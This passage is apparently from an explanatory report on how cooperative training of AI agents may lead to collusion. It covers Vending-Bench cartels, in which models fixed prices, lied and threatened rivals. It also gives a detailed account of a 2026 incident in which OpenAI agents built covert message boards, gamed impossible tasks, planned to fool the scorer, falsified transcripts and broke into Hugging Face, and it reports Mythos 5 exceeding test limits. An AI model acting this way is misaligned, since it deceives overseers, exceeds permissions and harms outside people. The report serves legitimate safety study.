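where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as a shuffling of the nine identical levers.

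In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. In one test, self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Other-play, which shuffled the colours during training, raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict which cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

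Twenty members of a board-game club then played with the bots, averaging 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Some private conventions remained, however. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours could not prevent.

A private convention would make collusion between copies harder for a monitor to read, but it would also exclude partners who did not know it. Language models have less need of one because they start with a shared language. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) examined what models do when a shared language is not enough to coordinate. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that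 Bob sees the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong guess loses 10. With a stranger, Alice's best choice is to remove the wall, because they have not agreed what the light means.

Many leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that any code was arbitrary, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. Gemini chose consistently enough to succeed with a copy of itself, but this was not a general ability. When the researchers told models that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and now always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw.

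The game involved no training, so it shows how current models behave but not how more team training would change them. Hayler and colleagues note that developers may optimise models to work with copies of themselves as subagents. Limits on message length could add to the problem by favouring shorthand that people struggle to read. But agents can also collude in plain English if nobody reads their messages.

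### What developers have published

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has given the clearest public account of training an orchestrator. Its announcement of Kimi K2.5 describes a model that learns to split a task among up to 100 subagents, with up to 1,500 tool calls in total. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6.

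During this training, only the orchestrator learns, and the subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model. The Prompt Engineering Guide, an online reference, gives two reasons for keeping the subagents fixed: a correct answer does not show that every subagent did well, and training with several agents is unstable.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

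The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the task. Moonshot added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for creating subagents, because orchestrators otherwise tended to do all the work themselves. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually lowers both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, which leaves only the reward for the result.

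Moonshot also measures time in a way that favours useful division of work. At each stage it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{Critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right).$$

If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 32 steps. Splitting the longest job into two 15-step jobs reduces the count to 17, but adding an idle subagent doesn't change it. Moonshot reports that the trained system finishes tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

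This method is weaker evidence for learned collusion than one might expect from the phrase "trained swarm". The subagents receive no reward, so the training cannot directly teach them to help one another. It teaches the orchestrator to delegate and to use the subagents' results. The useless subagents are a small example of how a reward for working together can produce more of it than the task needs, and Moonshot found a way to discourage this excess.

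Other leading developers have published less. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no public statement from OpenAI or Anthropic on whether they trained their models to coordinate. OpenAI has since described its delegation samples, but not how it rewards them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results for teams of agents on web research and programming, but its description of training does not mention subagents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents much as OpenAI does. If so, comparing the two companies' methods would help show how easily unwanted coordination arises.

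### Three ways to reward a group

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares three kinds of group training and expects each to cause different problems.

Fully cooperative training rewards agents for the group's success. Anderson is mainly concerned about deference, where an agent drops its own task for one that the group assigns. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training played an important part in making its agents defer to others. Deference is useful when a subagent's orchestrator has a legitimate plan, but dangerous when an agent treats any group of agents as an orchestrator. Anderson also expects that limits on tokens and turns will reward terse communication that is harder for people to monitor.

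In relative-performance training, agents share a task, but each is rewarded according to how much it appears to have contributed. This gives them a reason to exaggerate their own part and to hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it. In the earlier example, if an agent's reward were its own result minus its partner's, $a$ would be $-1$. Explaining the bug would then lower the agent's reward by 4 points, while sabotage that lowered its own result by 1 point and its partner's by 3 would raise its reward by 2. Such agents are unlikely to protect each other, but they are poor teammates and may deceive whoever judges their contributions.

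Competitive training gives agents separate and often opposing goals, such as making the most money in a market. Anderson expects it to encourage exploitation and attempts to control other agents. Agents that learn to resist manipulation by rivals may also become harder for people to correct. Agents trained to compete can still collude, as the pricing experiments showed.

| Training | What raises an agent's reward | Main hazards |
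|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | The group's success | Deference to any group, large-scale collusion, messages people cannot read |
| Relative performance | A larger apparent contribution than others | Free-riding, false claims of credit, hidden work |
| Competitive | Its own success against rivals | Conflict, exploitation, cartels when they pay |

The best-documented cartels come from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which models run competing vending machines at the same location and can message each other. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 arranged with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also formed cartels, and the three models between them lied about paying refunds and used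 their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic traced part of this behaviour to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, which it found had contributed to "misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It removed this training for Opus 4.8, and the new model was more honest but worse at business. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted prices about twice as high.

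Anderson writes that the bad behaviours, including cartels, disappeared when Anthropic removed the training. Andon Labs, however, reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it agreed to a joint price rise and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

Anthropic's explanation mentions dishonesty but not cartels, and the comparison between the two models does not isolate the cause of either. The models may differ in more than the training that Anthropic removed, and a model that is bad at business may be worse at organising a cartel. The prompt also matters, since the instructions in Vending-Bench were to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. At most, the comparison supports the claim that competitive training made cartels more common. That training cannot have been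 the only cause, because some cartels still formed without it.

Later models returned to price fixing. In a match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only one to propose it, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though these are small samples. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and then broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A model trained to protect its partners would presumably have broken fewer truces.

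### Can developers confine cooperation?

The pessimistic argument is that a developer cannot train wanted cooperation without also training unwanted cooperation, because both require the same abilities. A line in the instructions may be the only difference between passing a finding to a teammate and passing an answer to another test-taker. An agent trained on thousands of team tasks has been rewarded thousands of times for cooperating and perhaps never for holding back.

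Two acts can require the same ability even when only one of them is appropriate. Developers already train models to explain how a virus spreads but to refuse to help make one more contagious. Agents could similarly learn that they may cooperate only with certain partners, through certain channels and on certain tasks.

A small calculation shows what this would require. In the earlier example, explaining a bug raised the team's reward by 2. Let a share $q$ of training tasks forbid help, with a penalty of $c$ for giving it. If the agent cannot tell which tasks these are, helping changes its reward on average by

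$$2(1-q) - cq,$$

which is positive as long as $q < 2/(2+c)$. With a penalty of 6, training favours helping everywhere if fewer than a quarter of tasks forbid it, and nowhere if more than a quarter do. Neither result is what the developer wants. If the agent can tell the tasks apart, it can learn to help in one kind and work alone in the other. So the developer has to make the limits visible to the agent and include tasks in which overstepping them costs reward.

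The Hanabi results suggest that such a lesson may not extend far beyond the cases seen in training. Shuffling the colours removed conventions that depended on particular colours, but not the one that treated every colour hint alike. Likewise, an agent that loses reward for sharing answers in a chat tool may learn only to avoid sharing them there, and still share them through a common folder. Training would have to vary the partners and channels widely for the agent to learn a general rule against sharing answers.

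Instructions can also change how models coordinate. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of general principles for working with unfamiliar partners and added it to the models' prompts. In the cat-and-dog game, the models then consistently removed the wall and took the guaranteed 5 points. But these models were trying to coordinate well and lacked a good method. That problem is easier to fix than one where an agent expects to gain by ignoring its instructions.

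In the vending simulation, Opus 4.8 paid attention to what was allowed but interpreted the rules loosely. Before the 34% price rise, it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, noted that the rules did not seem to forbid price coordination, and went ahead. On another occasion, it turned down a similar deal as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs judged that when the model declined unethical actions, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences rather than on ethical grounds. Such restraint could fail whenever an agent believes nobody will notice.

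The pessimistic argument is therefore stronger on whether agents can collude than on whether they will, because models respond to rules about when to cooperate. The hardest case is an agent whose instructions don't mention other agents. If it was meant to work alone and finds a message from another agent offering help, it has to infer whether it may reply, and most of its experience with such messages may come from tasks in which replying was right.

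## What did OpenAI's agents do in the summer of 2026?

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during training began leaving messages for one another on a makeshift message board. Two months later, hundreds of agents used a similar board to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The two main accounts of these events are OpenAI's technical report and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who came from the AI testing organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

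The agents worked in separate sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. But they could all fetch software from the same internal store, a program called Artifactory, and they used it as an unsanctioned channel.

### From a note to a break-in

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. According to OpenAI, the agent guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for a copy. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login for installing software. By 26 May, agents had used information from this first message board to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do.

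In late June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator rights over the store. The agents used it so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. The company resumed the tests the next day, although some staff had already seen agents using the board.

In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

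OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents' activity in the store and found that it could create folders there, so it created one whose name was a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages as folder names.

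They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting the weakness. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken this shortcut. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, but OpenAI had not set one up, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

This search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find data showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and took private data and code.

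Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

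The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched. It is unclear how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board. The 90% figure applies only to agents that were already cooperating.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced it on 21 July.

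### How reliable is this account?

The basic counts are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main board and the transcripts of most agents that used it. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they could see only a little over 90% of the activity.

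Agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of these methods. The investigators found no sign of falsification on a larger scale, but falsification done well would be hard to spot.

The agents' aims are less certain, because the AI agents that did most of the reading were unreliable. One reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, and the reading agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reading agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated its seriousness, because the board had approved the change.

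OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates, restricted how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote, and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They could not run new tests on the research model, and their remit did not include how its behaviour arose in training.

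### Who was in charge?

About ten hours after the first message on the main board, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived with a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes so it could take over the research. The second agent became the most prominent organiser on the board and is called the lead agent below.

The lead agent sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Most concerned three ways of making a cheat look legitimate: swapping the program under attack for an easier one, falsifying transcripts, and tampering with the scoring. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received work from the lead agent, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

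The lead agent was never in full command, however. It sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were organising the attack. Agents used the board more for discussion than for giving orders. Excluding files, more than half of the messages that investigators could classify shared information or ideas, about a quarter were questions or requests, and only about 5% were mainly about coordination.

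OpenAI's agents took assignments from an unfamiliar agent that had a good set of notes, a large budget and a plan. The developer normally chooses the orchestrator in a team of agents, but nobody at OpenAI had appointed a leader.

### HOLD and VETO

The agents developed rules for managing what they shared. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action. An "owner" had sole charge of a file or project.

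Sometimes these rules worked well. One team had made a replacement for a program used in the test, and only the replacement's owner was supposed to write to the shared copy. The copy disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A teammate had a backup but was reluctant to break the rule, so it looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and uploaded the backup when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate, and resumed control.

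Other agents followed the rules literally without giving anyone a real say. One said it would take a riskier action unless another agent vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. No agent vetoed the action, and it went ahead.

The rules could also restrain agents. One agent had found a way to send email from a hacked account and asked the board for consent to use it to ask a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, however, an agent that had obtained login details for a cloud service reasoned that it was free to try them because the board had issued no HOLD.

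In both cases, the agents looked to the board for permission, although the people who ran the test had never given it any authority. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues had all the transcripts searched for agents that thought of alerting people. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others that they had no way to do it.

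### Did the agents sacrifice themselves for the group?

An agent could usually help the board and itself at the same time, because a general method of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, allowing several motives for each. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, but on this evidence joining the attack is a poor test of whether agents would put others first.

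A better test of cooperation is whether agents helped others when doing so put their own scores at risk. Once an agent submitted its answer, its run ended, so it could not see how the scorer worked. An agent called 49903 suggested that agents about to finish leave behind a program that would report on the scoring to those still running. An agent that did this would never see the report, and a fault in the program could ruin its score. Several agents did it anyway, and one described it in its reasoning as altruistic.

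The lead agent later appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run risky experiments. Agents also asked one another directly to run them. Agent 53927 agreed to try something that might crash it permanently and promised to report the result, but never did. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents expressed growing concern, then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

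Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. Agents that had already seen the flag through the shortcut called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to detect this in their transcripts and fail them. One of them, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A decided to go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

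Another poisoned agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance. Other agents pressed it, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Agent 49903 chose differently when its own turn came. It was more than 90% confident that its flag was correct and thought its experiment carried a real risk of failure. Minutes before submitting, it deleted the reporting program it had encouraged others to use.

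These agents seem to have weighed the group's gain against their own chance of passing, and to have given up that chance mostly when they thought it was already gone. They were still somewhat willing to help, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to run the experiments. The investigators also noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But the evidence for self-sacrifice is weak, because it rests on a few anecdotes, most of them picked out by AI agents.

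The volunteers were also wrong to think they would lose almost nothing by making the sacrifice. OpenAI had no check for the shortcut, so a poisoned agent could still have received a full score by submitting its flag.

### Quarrels and wasted work

The lead agent complained early on about too much duplicated work, but the duplication continued. For example, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. The first mailbox stayed empty, but the second caught on because the list of messages had by then become too long to read conveniently.

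Agents also got in one another's way. One discovered that someone had changed a shared file despite its HOLD, which meant that its next job would run the wrong program. It suspected recklessness or malice and set out to reverse the change. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. The agents responded by adopting digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. At least 19 agents joined, sending 429 signed messages, but one acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

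False information spread as well. Some agents accidentally triggered the programs they had set up to report on the scorer, and had to apologise for the false alarms. Another agent used the interval between two waves of computer resets to predict a third, and persuaded others to hurry their experiments. The third wave came much later than predicted.

By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to beat the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several intermediate goals that a single agent probably could not have, such as learning part of how the scorer ran, but they could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They also warn that their reading agents may have made the activity look more coordinated and impressive than it was.

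### The German wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki called DSEwiki. The agents posted under 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They shared test answers, discussed how to get around their restrictions, and considered how to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators.

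The four researchers think the agents were doing a web research task in which they were allowed to read the internet but not write on it. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that the agents found a way to use their read access to post messages. Ars Technica instead describes the setting as probably a test of hacking ability. The four researchers worked from outside the company and had to infer the agents' instructions, whereas Wijk and colleagues could read the transcripts.

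It was also unclear at first whose agents they were. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone able to edit the wiki could have written that. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson would not confirm it. Three days later, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents and reported that the company had kept quiet about them for weeks.

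The number of agents is uncertain too, because an agent can use more than one name and different agents can pick the same one. On the Hugging Face message board, each name usually belonged to a single agent, but the investigators became confident of this only once they could trace messages to transcripts.

Other people soon looked for more. One independent researcher gave the posts to his own AI agent and had it search the web for similar names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, many have not been independently confirmed, and most have not been linked to any company.

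Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they thought the agents behind these further posts were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because the agents behind the posts were allowed to use the web and did not have to escape a sandbox to reach it. If so, agents used unsanctioned channels in at least two quite different settings, and a badly protected software store cannot fully explain the first message board. But if OpenAI developed both groups of agents, the way it trains its models may still be a common cause.

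### Mythos 5 in separate test runs

A smaller case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran hacking challenges 122 times across seven models. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of those runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test in ten runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

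One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these. The security company NeuralTrust says that some of the later agents thought they had found a competitor in the challenge, while others recognised another copy of themselves. One agent wrote a set of informal ground rules for the agents now sharing its resources.

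Most of what AISI found was not collusion between agents. In the most serious run, an agent acting alone tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.

Even the shared accounts are ambiguous evidence of cooperation. An agent that takes over what it believes is a competitor's account is exploiting an opportunity, which doesn't require cooperation. The open offer of help and the ground rules are better evidence that agents wanted to work together.

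The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and it had not told them to stay away from real people. AISI is unsure how well the agents understood that their actions were affecting the real world. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, a situation much like that of the OpenAI agents given impossible tasks. But in some runs, agents overstepped the limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

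## Did cooperative training cause it?

OpenAI believes cooperative training caused the collusion, at least in part. The company trains its leading models to delegate work to a few subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. Cooperating earns reward in those tasks, and OpenAI thinks the habit carried over to tasks in which the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised a channel. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks made agents more likely to think of using the software store as a message board in July. The research model behind most of the break-in had many chances to learn this habit, since OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other skills.

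An improvised channel often began when an agent left a file in a shared place, as a reminder to itself or to test what the system allowed. Another agent would find the file, conclude that other agents were around, and start writing to them. In an example that OpenAI made up but considers typical, an agent hides a message in a web address, giving the answer to question 12 of a test and asking for the answer to question 19.

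OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists three contributors besides cooperative training: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and agents taking on one another's goals. So OpenAI does not claim that cooperative training was enough by itself, and how much it contributed remains an open question.

### The evidence from training

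OpenAI's main evidence comes from one of the training runs that produced the research model. After the incident, the company searched the run for unauthorised communication, using monitors that read chains of thought. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to exchange, rose sharply.

The flat rate doesn't quite fit OpenAI's explanation. If training was reinforcing the habit, agents should have communicated more often as training went on. The model may have acquired the habit before this run began.

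Another possibility is that the habit was too rare for the effect of reinforcement to show. In the simple model of an agent that can explain a bug to its partner, a training step changed the agent's parameter by $p(1-p)$ times the gain in reward, where $p$ is the probability that the agent explains the bug. The rate of a rare behaviour can therefore look almost flat for a long time even when the behaviour is rewarded. For example, if sending an unauthorised message brings a gain of 2 and agents start out sending one in 0.1% of attempts, they need about 250 steps to reach 0.2%, but only about 255 more to reach 50%.

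The same model makes the rise in serious cases harder to explain by reinforcement alone. While a behaviour is rare, its relative growth per step is roughly its frequency $p$ times the gain. If serious cases were a tenth as common as unauthorised messages in general, they would need more than ten times the gain to grow proportionally faster. It seems more likely that they grew because something else was growing too.

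One possible cause is the agents' skill at getting into places where they did not belong. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during training, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It managed to write files into the environment where the original was stored, copied the original into its answer, and earned the reward. This skill gives an agent more to share, even if it is no more inclined to share. The message board was also filling up with useful material in May and June.

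The trend therefore fits OpenAI's explanation but gives little reason to prefer it to other explanations. OpenAI has not published the same measurements for a model trained without the collaboration tool.

### Could cheating explain it?

An agent optimizing only for its own score could treat other agents as a resource, like a login left exposed on the internet. It would go to the board when stuck, take whatever helped, and give something back only if that raised its score.

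Much of the agents' reasoning fits this description. Wijk and colleagues sorted 100 agents by their main reason for joining the attack. About 60 wanted to understand or get at the scorer, and about 30 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The software developer Simon Willison suspects that the main cause is training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, where a model may take any steps that reach the goal. He notes that developers add safety training much later. The timing of safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, also took part, though with some of its safeguards off.

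Impossible tasks would make such an agent desperate for help. With 93% of the tasks discussed on the board coming from the 198 that no model had solved, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Part of this difference may arise because agents with impossible tasks have more chances to find the board. They keep looking around for hours or days, while an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops.

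Some tasks with no legitimate solution may still have been counted as solved. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets (roughly 270 to 360 tasks) cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. If that is right, models had produced the correct flag for at least 70 of these tasks. They could have done so by cheating, since OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

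Impossible tasks explain why agents looked for help, but not why other agents gave it. If agents cared only about their own scores, we would expect them to bargain. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered to guard another's files in exchange for the same, but these were a tiny part of the activity. Most agents shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, often with no clear benefit to their own task.

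Training could have taught the agents to share even without a team reward. As described earlier, a basic algorithm gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Suppose an agent reads an answer on a message board, posts an answer of its own, and scores above average. Only the reading raised its score, but the update makes both reading and posting more likely. This could happen with OpenAI's example of a message that both gives an answer and asks for one. Agents rewarded as individuals might then learn to share, as long as the agents that shared were also the ones reading the board.

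Anderson argues that the incident would be less worrying if subagent training largely explained it than if agents had learned to coordinate as a general strategy for earning rewards. Developers can change how they train subagents, but it would be much harder to remove every situation in which agents might discover that talking to each other earns rewards.

### Training while the board existed

OpenAI trained the research model in the same weeks that agents were using the first message board. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, told the Black Hat security conference in August that the incident had begun as early as May, during reinforcement learning of an internal model. The model could therefore have learned from direct experience that a software store is a good place to find other agents, rather than by generalizing from what it learned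 with the official tool.

If cooperative training caused the collusion, agents should have quickly rebuilt the board after OpenAI erased it. They started two separate boards within about a day of the tests resuming. The agent that started the main one, PHASEONE10841, did not know that others had been using a different part of the store for about five hours. Two independent inventions on the same day suggest that agents running on this model came up with the idea easily.

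However, after PHASEONE10841 learned that it could create folders in the store, it spent about seven hours exploring other uses for them and working on its task before it asked anyone for help, so it was not just repeating a routine. Newcomers to the board also tended to react with astonishment. This is weak evidence that the agents had not learned the behavior from the first board, since training can give a model a habit without any memory of how the habit arose.

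Learning from the board cannot explain how the board began. The agent that left the first note had nothing to lose by asking, and its reasoning shows it did not expect a reply. The note could reflect a habit of cooperation or just an agent trying every option it could think of. The replies would be more informative, but OpenAI has not said why the first agents to reply did so.

### Did agents just follow their peers?

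An agent that arrives at a busy message board may copy what it finds there. If so, we would expect agents to behave worse after reading the board than before, and to drop any doubts when they see others carry on. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Imitation helps explain how the attack spread, but the agents that started each board had nobody to imitate. It also doesn't explain why some agents read the same messages and refused. OpenAI quotes one agent that saw others breaking into Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and decided not to join.

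The board's influence is hard to measure, even among agents that joined in. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have used their peers' example to justify something they were inclined to do anyway. To separate the board's influence from that inclination, a researcher would have to show the board to some agents and hide it from others with the same task.

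Cooperative training is a more natural explanation when agents follow a peer's instructions rather than its example. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. One researcher interviewed by Wijk and colleagues noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with others in certain cases, which could explain why they took such messages as instructions.

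### Team spirit or obedience

The best evidence that the agents were doing more than cheating is that some risked their own scores for others. Cooperative training could lead to such sacrifices in two ways. A team reward would teach an agent to weigh the group's gain against its own loss, so it should take the risk unasked when the gain looks large. Training as a subagent would teach it to carry out other agents' requests, so it should take the risk when asked.

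The July agents did both. Several of the first agents to leave behind programs that would report on the scorer did so without being assigned to. The lead agent's recruiters brought in most of the later volunteers. When KAM1196A promised to run its experiment, it reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

However, many of the agents that volunteered thought they had little left to lose. A desire for individual gain still wouldn't explain why they would help, but an agent needs only a slight inclination to help others when it loses nothing by doing so, and the model could have acquired that inclination from many sources.

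Training agents to be helpful to people could also have led them to collude, because an agent that has learned to answer every polite request might answer other agents' requests too. If this were the main cause, though, the agents would probably have shown some concern for the people affected. A few restrained themselves, but none warned anyone.

Cooperative training probably contributed. The free sharing, the readiness to take assignments and the occasional sacrifices are easier to explain with it than without it. But the impossible tasks and long running times probably account for more of the incident's scale, because without them far fewer agents would have looked for a way out.

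### Comparing models

Anthropic's Mythos 5 did something similar on a much smaller scale, in tests where some challenges also seemed impossible. This suggests that agents don't need OpenAI's training to behave this way. Either an apparently impossible task and a shared place to write are enough to start such behaviour, or Anthropic's training has taught its models similar habits. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how Anthropic trains subagents.

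Claude agents don't cooperate with every agent they meet. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents shared a codebase, but each was told to convert it to a different programming language. They often tried to stop one another, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. Among OpenAI's agents, one agent's success did not prevent another's, so the two cases do not show that Claude is less cooperative.

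Comparing two OpenAI models would be more useful, but OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched with each. A search for users of the main board found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If about a tenth of all the agents launched ran on Sol, the two models were equally likely to use the board. If half did, the research model was about nine times as likely to use it. Even with the launch numbers, the comparison would not isolate the effect of cooperative training, because the research model was also unusually persistent and had trained while the first board existed.

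### What outsiders could not check

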